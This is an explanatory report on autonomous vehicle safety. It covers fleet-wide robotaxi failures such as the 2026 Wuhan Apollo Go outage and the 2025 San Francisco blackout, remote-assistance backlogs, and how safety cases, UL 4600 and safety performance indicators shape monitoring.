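The term "minimal risk condition" can also mislead because moving to reach one can increase the risk. The Cruise car had stopped in the outermost lane of a street with a 25 mph limit, with a bicycle lane to its right. It then moved to find a position that its software would accept as a minimal risk condition, although almost any movement was worse for the person underneath it than staying still.

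Companies also have a legitimate reason to make their cars pull over quickly, since a car blocking the street can delay an ambulance. Stranded robotaxis had blocked traffic and emergency crews in San Francisco before the crash, and Koopman suggests that criticism of those incidents may have influenced Cruise's design. But keeping the street clear is a poor reason for a car to move within a twentieth of a second of hitting someone.

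The evidence supports a default response that depends on the road and the event. After contact with a possible pedestrian on a city street, the car should stay still until a person has looked through its cameras. On a motorway with no sign of a collision, it should try to leave the traffic lanes while it still can. A collision on a motorway is the hardest case because someone may be under the car and following traffic may hit it. The car may have no safe option, but it needs to warn other drivers with its hazard lights and get help at once.

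Stopping in the lane after a single fault may be acceptable on slow streets, but before a company operates on motorways, it should show that its vehicles can still reach the shoulder or an exit after any single failure. Waiting for remote assistance works only if someone answers promptly, which becomes harder when many vehicles stop at once.

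## Faults that strike many vehicles at once

Robotaxis from one company can stop together because they depend on the same software, services and staff. A recovery crew can usually clear one stopped car before it causes much trouble, but if a hundred stop in the same city within a few minutes, there are too few crews, and they get stuck in the resulting traffic.

### What a fleet shares

| What the cars share | Example of a fault | What each car can detect |
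|---|---|---|
| Software version | A bug that appears only on a certain date | Often nothing, because every copy runs as written |
| Map | A lane edge drawn in the wrong place | A mismatch, if the car compares the map with the road |
| Cloud services | A server stops answering | Silence, but not its cause |
| Data network | Mobile masts lose power | Silence, but not its cause |
| Remote assistance staff | More questions than the staff can answer | A long wait |
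| Power and charging | A blackout at the depot | Its own battery level |

Backup computers inside each car offer little protection if they all depend on the same server and that server fails. Several shared systems can also fail at once, since a blackout can cut power to traffic lights, mobile masts and charging depots.

A single car also has no information about how many others have stopped. Its software may correctly rate stopping in the lane as safer than driving on, because other drivers can go around one stationary car, but this rating assumes that the rest of the street network still works.

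Suppose an ambulance has to pass through 20 of a district's 500 street blocks. If one robotaxi has stopped somewhere in the district, the chance that it is on the ambulance's route is 4%. If 100 robotaxis have stopped at random places, the chance of meeting at least one is

1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

and the ambulance will meet four on average. It may get past each of them, but it loses time at every one, and a detour is likely to have stopped cars on it as well.

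### The same average, a different worst day

Two hypothetical fleets each have 1,000 cars, and each car stops unexpectedly once in 1,000 days on average. In the first fleet, the faults are independent, as with worn connectors. In the second, they all come from one shared server, which fails once in 1,000 days on average and stops every car. The last row of the table assumes ten recovery crews that each clear two cars an hour.

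| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of stops per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days without any stop | 37% | 99.9% |
| Typical worst day in ten years | 6 stops | 1,000 stops |
| Time to clear the cars on that day | About half an hour | 50 hours |

A regulator who looked only at the average would consider the fleets equally reliable. In a one-year trial, the second fleet would probably look better, because its server has a 69% chance of not failing that year.

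Real fleets have both kinds of fault. If only 1% of each car's stops come from a fault that stops the whole fleet, such a fault will strike one city's fleet about once in 270 years. Across 100 cities with separate fleets of this kind, it would happen somewhere about every three years. If the cities shared a server, the fault would stop all their fleets at once.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on roads across Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Early the next morning, police said that the cars had stopped in the middle of roads and could not move, and that nobody was injured. They said the cause appeared to be a system failure, which they were still investigating.

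A traffic officer gave the widely quoted figure of at least 100 stopped cars in a video by the news outlet The Paper, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Apollo Go had around 1,000 cars in Wuhan (Smy, 2026, *China suspends robotaxi permits after mass outage*), so about one in ten of the fleet stopped. The reports do not give the number of cars in service that evening, so the fault may have stopped most of them or only a small share.

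Some of the cars stopped on fast roads. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes an account from a passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the city's Third Ring Road. The doors would open, but Lu stayed inside because of the heavy passing traffic. Customer service did not answer repeated calls, and a trip that normally takes 20 minutes took almost two hours. Online videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars. Smy cites a report of at least three accidents.

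The outage also overloaded passenger support. One passenger pressed the emergency button several times and was cut off each time, then called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Another passenger got through within seconds. That passenger's car had displayed a message that the driving system had a fault and help would arrive in five minutes, but nobody had come after ten, according to 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

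### What is known about the cause

The police gave the cause only as "system failure". An automated message in Lu's car gave it as a "network issue", and a customer service agent told the other stranded passenger much the same. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that communication between the cars and Baidu's servers had probably broken down, since a fault in the driving software was less likely to stop so many cars at once. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published in July, states without naming a source that the cars lost contact with the cloud and their software responded by stopping them where they were.

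Lu's account gives the communication theory some support. The car pulled off the main carriageway once the emergency call system responded, so its steering, motor and sensors apparently still worked, and it may have been waiting for an instruction. But a software bug that froze each car until staff intervened could look the same to a passenger. Zhu argues from the number of cars, but a bug in a shared software version can also stop many cars at once.

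If a server failed, the fault was external to each car, since a car with no faults of its own would also have stopped. It was internal to the fleet as a whole, because Baidu's servers are as much a part of the service as the cars' brakes. Baidu could have monitored the servers directly, whereas a car could detect only that the messages had stopped.

The remedy depends on the cause. A second mobile network would help if the first one had failed, but not if a server had crashed or a software update was faulty. Other companies therefore cannot check whether their own cars have the same weakness until Baidu or the authorities publish more about the cause.

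### China's permit freeze

On 2 April, an official at Wuhan's transport bureau said the authorities would publish the results of their investigation, according to 金融科技日报. By early September, Apollo Go had not disclosed what triggered the outage or what it had changed, and no official finding on the cause had appeared in these reports.

In April, before the public had an explanation for the outage, regulators stopped issuing new permits for Level 4 vehicles, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg story in The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Companies could not add robotaxis, start new test projects or expand to new cities. Three national agencies met officials from the cities with robotaxis and told local governments to review their operations and improve safety monitoring. Baidu's service in Wuhan remained suspended, while rivals such as Pony.ai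 and WeRide kept their existing services running.

The review ended in late June, and some cities gradually resumed issuing permits, according to a Bloomberg story in The Star, *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). One of the first new permits went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. Wuhan residents had been posting pictures of Apollo Go cars back on the road since early July, some with safety drivers inside.

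In early August passengers could reportedly book rides again in three Wuhan districts, mostly on simpler roads away from the centre. Users completed trips in one district, but in another the app accepted orders and no car came.

China also has a draft mandatory standard that addresses the suspected cause. According to the commentary in 凤凰网, the draft, completed on 16 June, requires an automated driving system to handle unstable communications or a failure of remote assistance with its own onboard systems. A car that stops in a live lane whenever it loses its connection would probably not meet that requirement.

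### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Three months before the Wuhan outage, Waymo's fleet had a similar problem with an external cause. A substation fire on 20 December 2025 cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes they also request confirmation from a remote assistance agent that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer.

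This worked for most of the afternoon. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but the blackout also caused a spike in confirmation requests that staff could not answer quickly. The company said it had adopted these requests as a precaution early on, when it had fewer cars, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

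The timeline below combines Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission with the city's response, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
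| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above normal |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car on its route delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car that is blocking a street near another fire |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports of stopped cars than at any other time |

The backlog does not explain the car at the substation, which was in the way more than two and a half hours before the requests surged, when Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals. Suspending the service stopped new trips but left the stationary cars in the streets.

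*Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reported that some experts suspected at the time that the cars had lost their mobile connection. In its filing, Waymo attributes the delays to the volume of requests and does not mention a lost connection. A car at a junction with no working traffic lights would wait in either case, but extra staff would help only if the cause was a backlog of requests.

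Waymo's emergency hotline was also overloaded. City dispatchers, who were already handling about 40% more emergency calls than usual, called it 31 times and spent a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Dispatchers had had similar trouble six months earlier, on 8 June 2025, when they called the hotline five times during another emergency and got no effective response until the mayor texted Waymo.

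The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stopped Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. The city believes the true numbers are higher, because its staff had more urgent work than filing reports.

### Did 1,500 cars stop?

During the blackout, Waymo reported 1,593 stoppages among the 829 cars that were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm, or about two per car. Several accounts, including one from SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), incorrectly give the figure as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the whole city. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* describes the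 figure correctly.

A stoppage here means a stop of at least two minutes in which the car could not continue without outside help. Waymo says that some of the 1,593 stoppages were unrelated to dark signals, and that the cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of them. Someone had to retrieve the rest, up to 64 cars. Waymo's spokesperson told KQED that roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and first responders retrieved two, but the city's records show first responders moving cars in at least four incidents.

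The 96% is a poor measure of how badly the cars blocked traffic, because it counts a two-minute stop the same as a fifty-minute one. Waymo has not published how long the stops lasted or where they happened. It initially treated the number of stoppages as confidential and told regulators in January only that its cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the total three weeks later.

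### How a backlog stops a fleet

A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly remote assistance can fall behind. Suppose a blackout makes 1,000 cars each send 6 requests an hour, while 30 agents each answer 60 an hour:

requests: 1,000 × 6 = 6,000 an hour

answers: 30 × 60 = 1,800 an hour

growth of the backlog: 6,000 − 1,800 = 4,200 an hour

That is 70 more waiting cars every minute. The growth slows as the queue lengthens, because a car waiting at one junction cannot send a request from the next. The queue levels off when the cars still moving send only as many requests as the staff can answer. In this example, 300 cars are then moving and 700 are waiting, each for about 23 minutes at a time. The queue reaches half its final length, 350 cars, in the first seven minutes.

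| Requests per car per hour | Cars stopped at any moment | Time each car waits for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 minute |
| 2 | 100 | 3 minutes |
| 3 | 400 | 13 minutes |
| 6 | 700 | 23 minutes |

Going from one request to two adds 84 stopped cars, and going from two to three adds 300. A company that has only operated its fleet under the conditions in the first line has little warning, because its staff keep up easily until demand exceeds what they can handle.

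Doubling the staff to 60 would still leave 400 cars stopped in the worst case, although each would wait only about 7 minutes. If the cars sent a quarter as many requests, the original 30 agents could answer them all. Waymo has reduced its cars' need to ask by adding a way to mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars, compared with one for every 33 in the example. Whether 70 is enough also depends on how many requests the cars make and how long each answer takes, which Waymo has not published. Because cities share the agents, Waymo can assign more of them to a city where many cars need help at once, but a large enough backlog there could delay answers to cars elsewhere.

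Philip Koopman, the safety researcher who analysed the Cruise crash, called the blackout an "operational management failure" in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. That description fits, because each car did what Waymo had designed it to do. But the design was also part of the problem, since engineers had chosen a cautious response for each car without limiting how many cars would need help at the same time.

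### Empty batteries in July 2026

Waymo's cars blocked San Francisco's streets again after the Fourth of July fireworks in 2026. Some got stuck in the crowds leaving the event, apparently ran out of battery, and stopped in the road, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). Waymo staff and the fire department needed several hours to remove them.

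A battery gauge in each car would not have shown early on how many cars were likely to run out of charge. If a stationary car uses 2 kilowatts for its computers and air conditioning, 10 kilowatt-hours will last it five hours. If a hundred cars enter the same jam with similar charge, they will all run out at about the same time, and each stranded car will make the jam longer for the rest. An operator would have to compare the charge of all the cars in the area with how long the jam was likely to last, and send some home while they could still move.

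### Releasing software in stages

A company can limit the damage from a bad update by installing it on a few cars first. Suppose an update contains a bug that stops a car once in 1,000 driving hours, and the fleet has 1,000 cars that each drive 12 hours a day. If every car gets the update at once, about 12 will stop on the first day. If only 20 cars get it, the company will need about 12.5 days to have a 95% chance of seeing a stop, but on average only three cars will stop in that time.

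Waiting is risky when the update fixes something dangerous. If the old software causes a crash once in 100,000 hours, the 980 cars still using it will have one or two crashes during those twelve and a half days. The company could restrict its service in the meantime, as Waymo did by keeping its cars off freeways before the construction-zone fix. Or it could release urgent fixes faster and accept more risk from new bugs.

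Staged release also misses faults that appear only at scale. If 20 cars each send 6 requests an hour, two agents can answer all 120. With the same software, 1,000 cars would send 6,000 requests an hour and overwhelm 30 agents. The test cars may also not encounter a blackout in twelve days, so engineers have to simulate one with requests from the whole fleet.

The company can use the same method for maps and server settings, since errors in these can also stop cars. It can also divide its servers so that one failure affects fewer cars. If ten separate sets of servers each support 100 cars, one failure stops 100 cars instead of 1,000. The average number of stopped cars stays the same because there are ten times as many sets that can fail, but the worst day is much less severe. The company must pay for the extra equipment, and the division does not help if all ten sets receive the same faulty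 update at once.

### Watching the fleet as a whole

Some faults are easier to detect in a fleet than in one car. The fleet described earlier, with independent faults and one stop a day, would have three stops within ten minutes by chance about once in 114 years. An alarm triggered by three stops within ten minutes would therefore detect a shared fault very early and almost never go off by chance.

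An alarm that triggers when several cars stop at once would also go off when a parade, a storm or a large crash stops healthy cars, so the operator needs to know what the stopped cars have in common. If they all run the new software version but are in different districts, the update is the likely cause. If they are in the same district but run different versions, the cause is probably local.

Waymo's filing describes a new alert that responds to a sudden rise in requests about dark signals. In December, requests surged five hours after the first signals went dark, and service was suspended nearly an hour later. In the example above, most of the damage occurred within half an hour, so an alert is useful only if someone has the authority to act on it at once. False alarms also do more harm at this level, because suspending a whole service leaves thousands of people without a ride.

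A fleet monitor that runs on the same servers as the service can fail along with it. The operator therefore needs a separate system that raises an alarm when many cars stop reporting at once.

### Driving without the cloud

A car that can finish its trip, or at least reach the kerb, using its own computers and stored map is much less exposed to a server failure. Zhu said the cars in Wuhan should ideally have been able to pull over when they lost contact. To do that, each car has to carry everything it needs for the manoeuvre, and engineers have to test the manoeuvre with the connection switched off.

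A car without a cloud connection cannot receive a warning about a closed street or a fire, and its operator cannot stop it if the software goes wrong. Local fallback is therefore probably safest when used briefly, such as to leave a fast road and park, unless the car has good evidence that the rest of its route is clear.

Reducing confirmation requests involves a similar trade-off. If crossing a dark signal without asking caused one collision per 100,000 crossings, and asking would prevent it, then not asking would cause an expected 0.07 collisions over 7,000 crossings. On a quiet night with two dark signals, asking is worthwhile because it causes almost no disruption. During a citywide blackout, asking may leave hundreds of cars standing at junctions, so it could be better to accept the small added risk of a collision. The right threshold for asking depends on real collision rates, which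 Waymo has not published for dark signals.

### Limiting how many cars stop

A company can also limit how many of its cars stop in one area. A car with failed steering must be allowed to stop, but the company can keep new cars out of a blacked-out district and recall those inside in small groups, so that fewer are exposed to the next problem. Waymo says it returned its cars to their depots in waves during the blackout, after suspending service.

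In the ambulance example, reducing the number of stopped cars from 100 to 25 only lowers the chance of meeting one from 98% to 64%. If the cars stop in parking bays and quiet side streets, far fewer will be in the ambulance's way, however many stop. Each car could store a list of such places near its route, so it could find one without a connection. Two cars may still choose the same bay, and a fleet that parks early earns less and serves fewer passengers.

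San Francisco wants regulators to require companies to scale their emergency plans with fleet size and test them in joint exercises with the city. Its fire and emergency departments also want Waymo's software to receive their "avoid the area" messages automatically. At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo manager said he could not commit to that, according to KQED. From 1 July 2026, state law requires operators to connect first responders who call the hotline to a person within 30 seconds. That would have spared the dispatcher a 53-minute call, though someone would still have had to move the car.

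State officials have also begun asking about such events when companies apply for permits. In 2026, staff at the Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo how it protects riders during operational disruptions, and Waymo added the information to its application in May, according to CPUC (2026).

### One fix also reaches every car

Defenders of shared software reply that it spreads corrections as efficiently as it spreads faults. After the blackout, Waymo updated its whole fleet to handle dark signals better, whereas nobody could retrain every human driver in San Francisco. Human drivers do not behave independently in a blackout either, and the city's streets would have been congested that evening even without robotaxis.

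This is an advantage for faults that can recur. If a shared fault would otherwise stop the fleet once a year, fixing it after the first event prevents all the later ones, whereas a thousand human drivers can keep making the same mistake for decades.

The first event still affects every exposed car, and a fix for one cause may not help with the next. Waymo's update for dark signals did not keep its cars from running out of battery six months later. A fix also depends on a correct diagnosis. Waymo identified the surge in requests within days and could start changing its software, while Apollo Go took four months to return to part of Wuhan. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, argued in the 2025 Axios article that Waymo should have anticipated the problem, since "California loses power all the time". A company that simulates a blackout with its full fleet can find and fix this kind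 of overload before it stops cars on the road.

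## How monitoring enters the safety case

Before a company puts driverless cars on public roads, it has to show in a safety case that its monitors, fallbacks and fleet controls together make the cars acceptably safe. The safety case also determines what the company has to keep checking after launch, because the facts it relies on may change.

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles that Underwriters Laboratories published in 2020, is built around the safety case. It sets out what the case should contain and leaves the choice of technology to the developer.

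### Claims, arguments and evidence

Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, divide a safety case into three parts. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the car detects a failed steering motor within 100 milliseconds". Evidence is a test result, an analysis or a record that bears on the claim. The argument is the explanation of why the evidence supports the claim. Suppose a car detects the fault in all 500 track tests. This result supports the claim only if the injected faults resemble those that occur on the road, and the argument has to include reasons to believe they do.

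Engineers split a large claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly. They often draw the resulting tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a set of standard symbols for claims, reasoning and evidence.

A safety case rarely amounts to proof. Wagner and Carlan distinguish a valid argument, whose premises would justify enough confidence in the conclusion if they were true, from a sound one, whose premises are also true. A developer might argue that a car can handle a city's roadworks because it recognizes every warning sign the city uses. If the city introduces a new sign, the argument is still valid but no longer sound, because that premise is now false. The car's self-checks will not detect the problem, because nothing in the car has changed.

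### A small argument tree

The top claim of a simple safety case might be that the vehicle is acceptably safe to drive without a human within its operational design domain (ODD). Four claims could support it.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle detects or tolerates internal faults in time | A list of possible faults, fault-injection tests with measured reaction times, and an analysis of whether backup channels are independent | A fault that no monitor covers, or that a monitor reports too late |
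| Misreadings of the road are rare or caught | Rates of missed objects in each kind of light and weather, and tests of the monitors on those misses | People whom both the detector and its monitor miss |
| Responses are safe where they occur | Tests of each response after correct and incorrect diagnoses, and crash data for stopped vehicles on each type of road | A stop in a fast lane, or a car that moves with someone underneath |
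| Shared faults are contained | Simulated outages with the whole fleet, staged software releases, and limits on stopped cars in one district | A server failure or a flood of requests that stops hundreds of cars |

All four claims have to be true. In the Tempe crash, the first was apparently true and the second was false. The first two also need a limit on false alarms. Otherwise, a developer could satisfy them with monitors so sensitive that the car keeps braking unnecessarily.

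A developer can split the first claim further, for example for a steering motor that loses power. In the tightest curve that JTEKT's engineers analysed, steering had to return within 240 milliseconds. The developer could claim that the monitor detects the loss within 100 milliseconds, that the backup takes over within another 100, that no single cause disables both motors, and that the ODD contains no curve that allows less than 240. Bench tests can support the first two of these claims, and an analysis of wiring and power supplies can support the third. The fourth depends on the map and the speed limit, so it may become false if the company adds a mountain road to its service, even if the steering hasn't changed.

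Claims can also depend on each other. The outages in Wuhan and San Francisco showed that a stop that is safe for one car may not be safe when a hundred cars stop at once, so evidence for the third claim holds only while the fourth is true.

Wagner and Carlan's published framework, developed at the consultancy Edge Case Research, organizes the case differently. Its top claim is that the "autonomous driver" is safe enough for its ODD. Three claims support it. One is that the developer designed and tested the system rigorously, which would cover most of the tree above. Another is that the company deals with hazards it discovers in operation, and the third is that the organization can be trusted, with a sound safety culture and good management.

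The small tree has no branch for the organization, but it needs one because organizational failures can contribute to crashes. The NTSB traced Uber's weak oversight of its operators to an inadequate safety culture, which test results for the car's software would not have revealed. Wagner and Carlan also warn developers not to justify low standards at launch by assuming that later updates will fix the bugs.

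### Finding the assumptions to monitor

Richard Hawkins and Philippa Ryan Conmy of the University of York developed a method that uses the safety case to decide what to monitor after launch (*Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, 2023). They argue that developers often monitor whatever data are available or rely on engineering judgement alone. In their method, engineers go through the safety case piece by piece and ask what could happen in service to make each claim, assumption or item of evidence false. Each answer is called a challenge, and the observations that would support it are called counter-evidence.

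For each kind of counter-evidence, the engineers specify what to measure, how to judge the measurement, and the value that triggers a review. In the York example, the claim is that the object-detection software meets its safety requirement, and the challenge is that it performs worse on the road than the requirement allows. The company therefore counts the pedestrians its fleet fails to detect per 1,000 miles, and a rate more than 10% above the rate in testing triggers a review.

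Suppose, using invented numbers, that the requirement allows 3 misses per 1,000 miles and testing found 2. The trigger is then 2.2. A fleet that reaches it still meets the requirement, but something differs from the tests, and the company has time to find out what. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy could place their trigger inside the safe range because performance in testing was comfortably better than required.

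The company also has to decide how many miles to count before it judges the rate. Even if the rate has not changed, a car will record three or more misses in about a third of 1,000-mile stretches by chance. Over 500,000 miles the fleet should record about 1,000 misses, and the chance of more than 1,100 is about 1 in 1,000. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 200 miles a day covers that distance in two and a half days, while one car would need nearly seven years.

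Counting misses is difficult because a car does not log a pedestrian it failed to detect. The company has to find the misses afterwards, perhaps by running a larger and slower network over the recordings, or by tracing back the path of someone the car detected late. Both methods overlook some people. The comparison with testing is therefore fair only if the company counted misses the same way in testing.

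Suppose the rate rises to 2.5. The tests may have been unrepresentative, the streets may have changed, a sensor may be underperforming, or the engineers may have set the trigger badly. If most of the extra misses come from one district after dark, the company has three options under the York method:

- It can rebut the challenge, for example by showing that the lidar detected all of those pedestrians in time.
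- It can restrict the cars, for example by keeping them out of the district at night, and state the restriction at the top of the safety case.
- It can ground the fleet until it has fixed the problem.

Rebuttals need particular scrutiny. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy allow a company to argue that a breach arose in unusual conditions that are unlikely to recur. Cruise's chief executive made much the same argument when he called the October 2023 crash an "edge case". A company that makes this argument should have to show from its own driving data how rare the conditions are.

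The York example has other monitors, including these.

| Assumption in the safety case | Trigger |
|---|---|
| The camera is still calibrated | More than six months since the last calibration |
| The camera drifts no faster than its designers assumed | Measured drift exceeds the assumed rate |
| The cars drive in conditions like those in the tests | Camera images fall outside the range of the test images |
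| The cars run the software that the developer tested | A car is running a version that nobody has approved |
| The hardware matches the test vehicle | Someone reports a changed sensor or processor |

A camera knocked out of alignment the day after its calibration would not reach the first trigger for six months, but the second might catch the misalignment within hours. The last trigger depends on someone filing a report. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy also count such procedures as monitors, so a mechanic who fits a different camera without recording it has in effect disabled a monitor.

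The method could also have helped Waymo before the San Francisco blackout. Its cars' behaviour at dark traffic lights relied on remote staff answering quickly. If a safety case had stated this assumption, engineers could have asked when it would become false and monitored the average wait for a response.

### Faults that the base vehicle left to its driver

Many driving systems are fitted to vehicles designed for human drivers. Uber used a Volvo XC90, and Cruise used a Chevrolet Bolt. The vehicle maker's own safety analysis usually assumes that a driver can deal with some faults.

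ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions in vehicle electronics, builds this assumption into its ratings. Engineers rate each hazard for severity from 1 to 3, for exposure from 1 to 4 and for controllability from 1 to 3. A controllability rating of 1 means that at least 99% of drivers could avoid harm, and a rating of 3 means that fewer than 90% could. The three ratings determine the hazard's "automotive safety integrity level" from A to D, with D the most demanding. The standard presents this as a table, which is equivalent to adding the ratings. A total of 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D.

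Suppose a maker rates failure of the motor that boosts the brakes at 3 for severity, 4 for exposure and 1 for controllability. Controllability is 1 because a warning light comes on and nearly every driver can press the pedal harder. The sum is 8, so the maker designs the booster to level B. A driving system that brakes through the booster can't press any harder, so without a driver, controllability becomes 3 and the sum becomes 10, which requires level D. The recommended limit on dangerous random hardware failures is ten times stricter at level D, even though the booster and its failure rate are the same.

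Koopman and Fratrik (2019) write in *Autonomous vehicle fault and failure* that wherever a safety standard relied on a driver to help handle a fault, the autonomous system must now do the driver's part. The developer can ask for a better brake booster, or fit a second means of braking and show that the driving system switches to it in time. The developer can't reuse the vehicle maker's level B analysis unchanged.

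A driving system can also hide a symptom that a human driver would have noticed. When a tyre slowly loses air and the car pulls to the right, a driver would feel the pull, but steering software corrects to the left and keeps the car in the middle of its lane until the tyre fails. The software could detect the pull by tracking how much steering it needs to go straight, but an engineer would have to know that the original analysis relied on the driver to feel it in order to add this check.

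The developer therefore needs information from the vehicle maker:

- every hazard whose rating depends on a driver, with what the driver is supposed to do and how quickly
- how the driver would learn of the fault, whether from a warning light, a noise or the feel of the pedal
- which of these warnings also appear as signals on the vehicle's internal network
- any later change to parts or software that affects the answers

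With this information, the developer can list the subsystems that must be free of faults in each driving mode. HORIBA MIRA (2023), an engineering consultancy, calls this a "Minimum Equipment List". For example, a car with a failed booster might be allowed to continue to a depot at 30 km/h but not to start another passenger trip. HORIBA MIRA ties these lists to the ODD, so a vehicle can have one list for normal driving and others for driving with a fault or in bad weather.

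Vehicle makers may not want to share their safety analyses, which can reveal weaknesses and trade secrets. In October 2026 the UK and its Vehicle Certification Agency considered whether authorities could approve a driving system separately from the vehicle, as they do with tyres and lights. According to GlobalAutoRegs, their paper says separate approval could avoid repeating the same assessment for each type of vehicle. It also lists three problems: the requirements are hard to divide, companies might withhold information from each other, and legal responsibility could be unclear. The booster illustrates all three, because it is safe enough in the original car and the driving system may work perfectly on its own, but together they can't stop the car reliably. The paper suggests that developers would still validate the system in actual vehicles.

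### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600 calls the measurements that test a safety case in this way safety performance indicators (SPIs). Philip Koopman, one of the standard's main contributors, and Aaron Kane define SPIs more strictly than the standard does in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021). Under their definition, an SPI consists of a measured value and a threshold and is tied to a claim in the safety case, which is false if the value crosses the threshold.

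The York trigger for missed pedestrians is an SPI because it has a measured rate, a threshold and a claim. A miss rate of 1% for one camera is not yet an SPI. Whether 1% is good enough depends on how many of the missed objects the other sensors detect, so the threshold has to account for them. The smoothness of a car's cornering is an SPI only if the safety case contains a claim that depends on it.

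An SPI also differs from a monitor that protects a car as it drives, such as one that detects a lidar failure the car must react to at once. If the fleet's miss rate gradually rises by 10%, no individual car has anything to react to, but the company has learned that part of its safety case is wrong.

Wagner and Carlan separate lagging indicators, which count harm or near misses on the road, from leading ones, such as sensor malfunctions and perception errors. Lagging indicators test the claims near the top of the tree but require a lot of driving data. Leading indicators test the smaller claims lower down and give earlier warnings, but only if they predict harm, so developers have to keep checking those predictions against what happens later.

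### One event in 100 million kilometres

Koopman and Kane give the example of a budget of one incident of a particular type per 100 million kilometres. One incident does not show that the fleet has exceeded its budget, because it may be the one that the budget allows. If incidents happen independently at exactly the budgeted rate, the probability of k incidents in that distance is

e⁻¹ ÷ k!

This gives a 37% chance of no incident, 37% of one, 18% of two and 8% of three or more. A company that treated three or more incidents as proof of a problem would therefore raise a false alarm in about one in twelve such periods.

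The opposite mistake is more likely. If the true rate is three times the budget, the fleet has a 42% chance of recording fewer than three incidents. A longer distance makes it much easier to tell the cases apart, as the next table shows for a limit of 16 incidents in a billion kilometres.

| True rate, compared with the budget | Chance of 3 or more in 100 million km | Chance of 16 or more in 1 billion km |
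|---|---|---|
| Equal | 8% | 5% |
| Double | 32% | 84% |
| Triple | 58% | 99.8% |

A robotaxi might drive 100,000 kilometres a year. Its chance of a year without an incident is 99.9% if the fleet meets its budget, and 99% if the fleet is ten times as dangerous as the budget allows. One car's year without an incident is therefore almost no evidence that the fleet meets its budget. A thousand such cars would cover 100 million kilometres in a year, but would need ten years to cover a billion.

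Incidents often differ in ways that the statistics don't capture. The Cruise dragging was a single event, but the investigation found a cause shared by every car with the same software. A company in that position should act without waiting for two more events. Counting incidents is most useful when investigators can't find a common cause, or when each incident seems minor.

Regulators are interested in leading indicators because lagging ones take years. GlobalAutoRegs summarizes a European Commission study from October 2026 that tested several leading indicators on SHRP2, a large collection of recordings of human drivers with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The study measured how well each indicator separated crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, and estimated time to collision scored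 0.832.

These are good scores, but they show only that crashes look different from normal driving in the recordings, not that a fleet with twice as many close approaches will have twice as many crashes. Driverless cars may also crash in ways that these measures do not detect. For example, the Cruise car's distance to the vehicle ahead did not indicate that it was about to drag someone.

### What the UN regulation requires

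The UN's driverless-vehicle regulation makes the safety case a condition of approval. The vote on 24 June 2026 did not complete its adoption, and in a notice of 30 July the United Nations (2026) still called it a draft, with the number 185 in brackets. Unless more than one-fifth of the participating countries object within six months, it will be adopted and enter into force on the same day, which should be around 30 January 2027.

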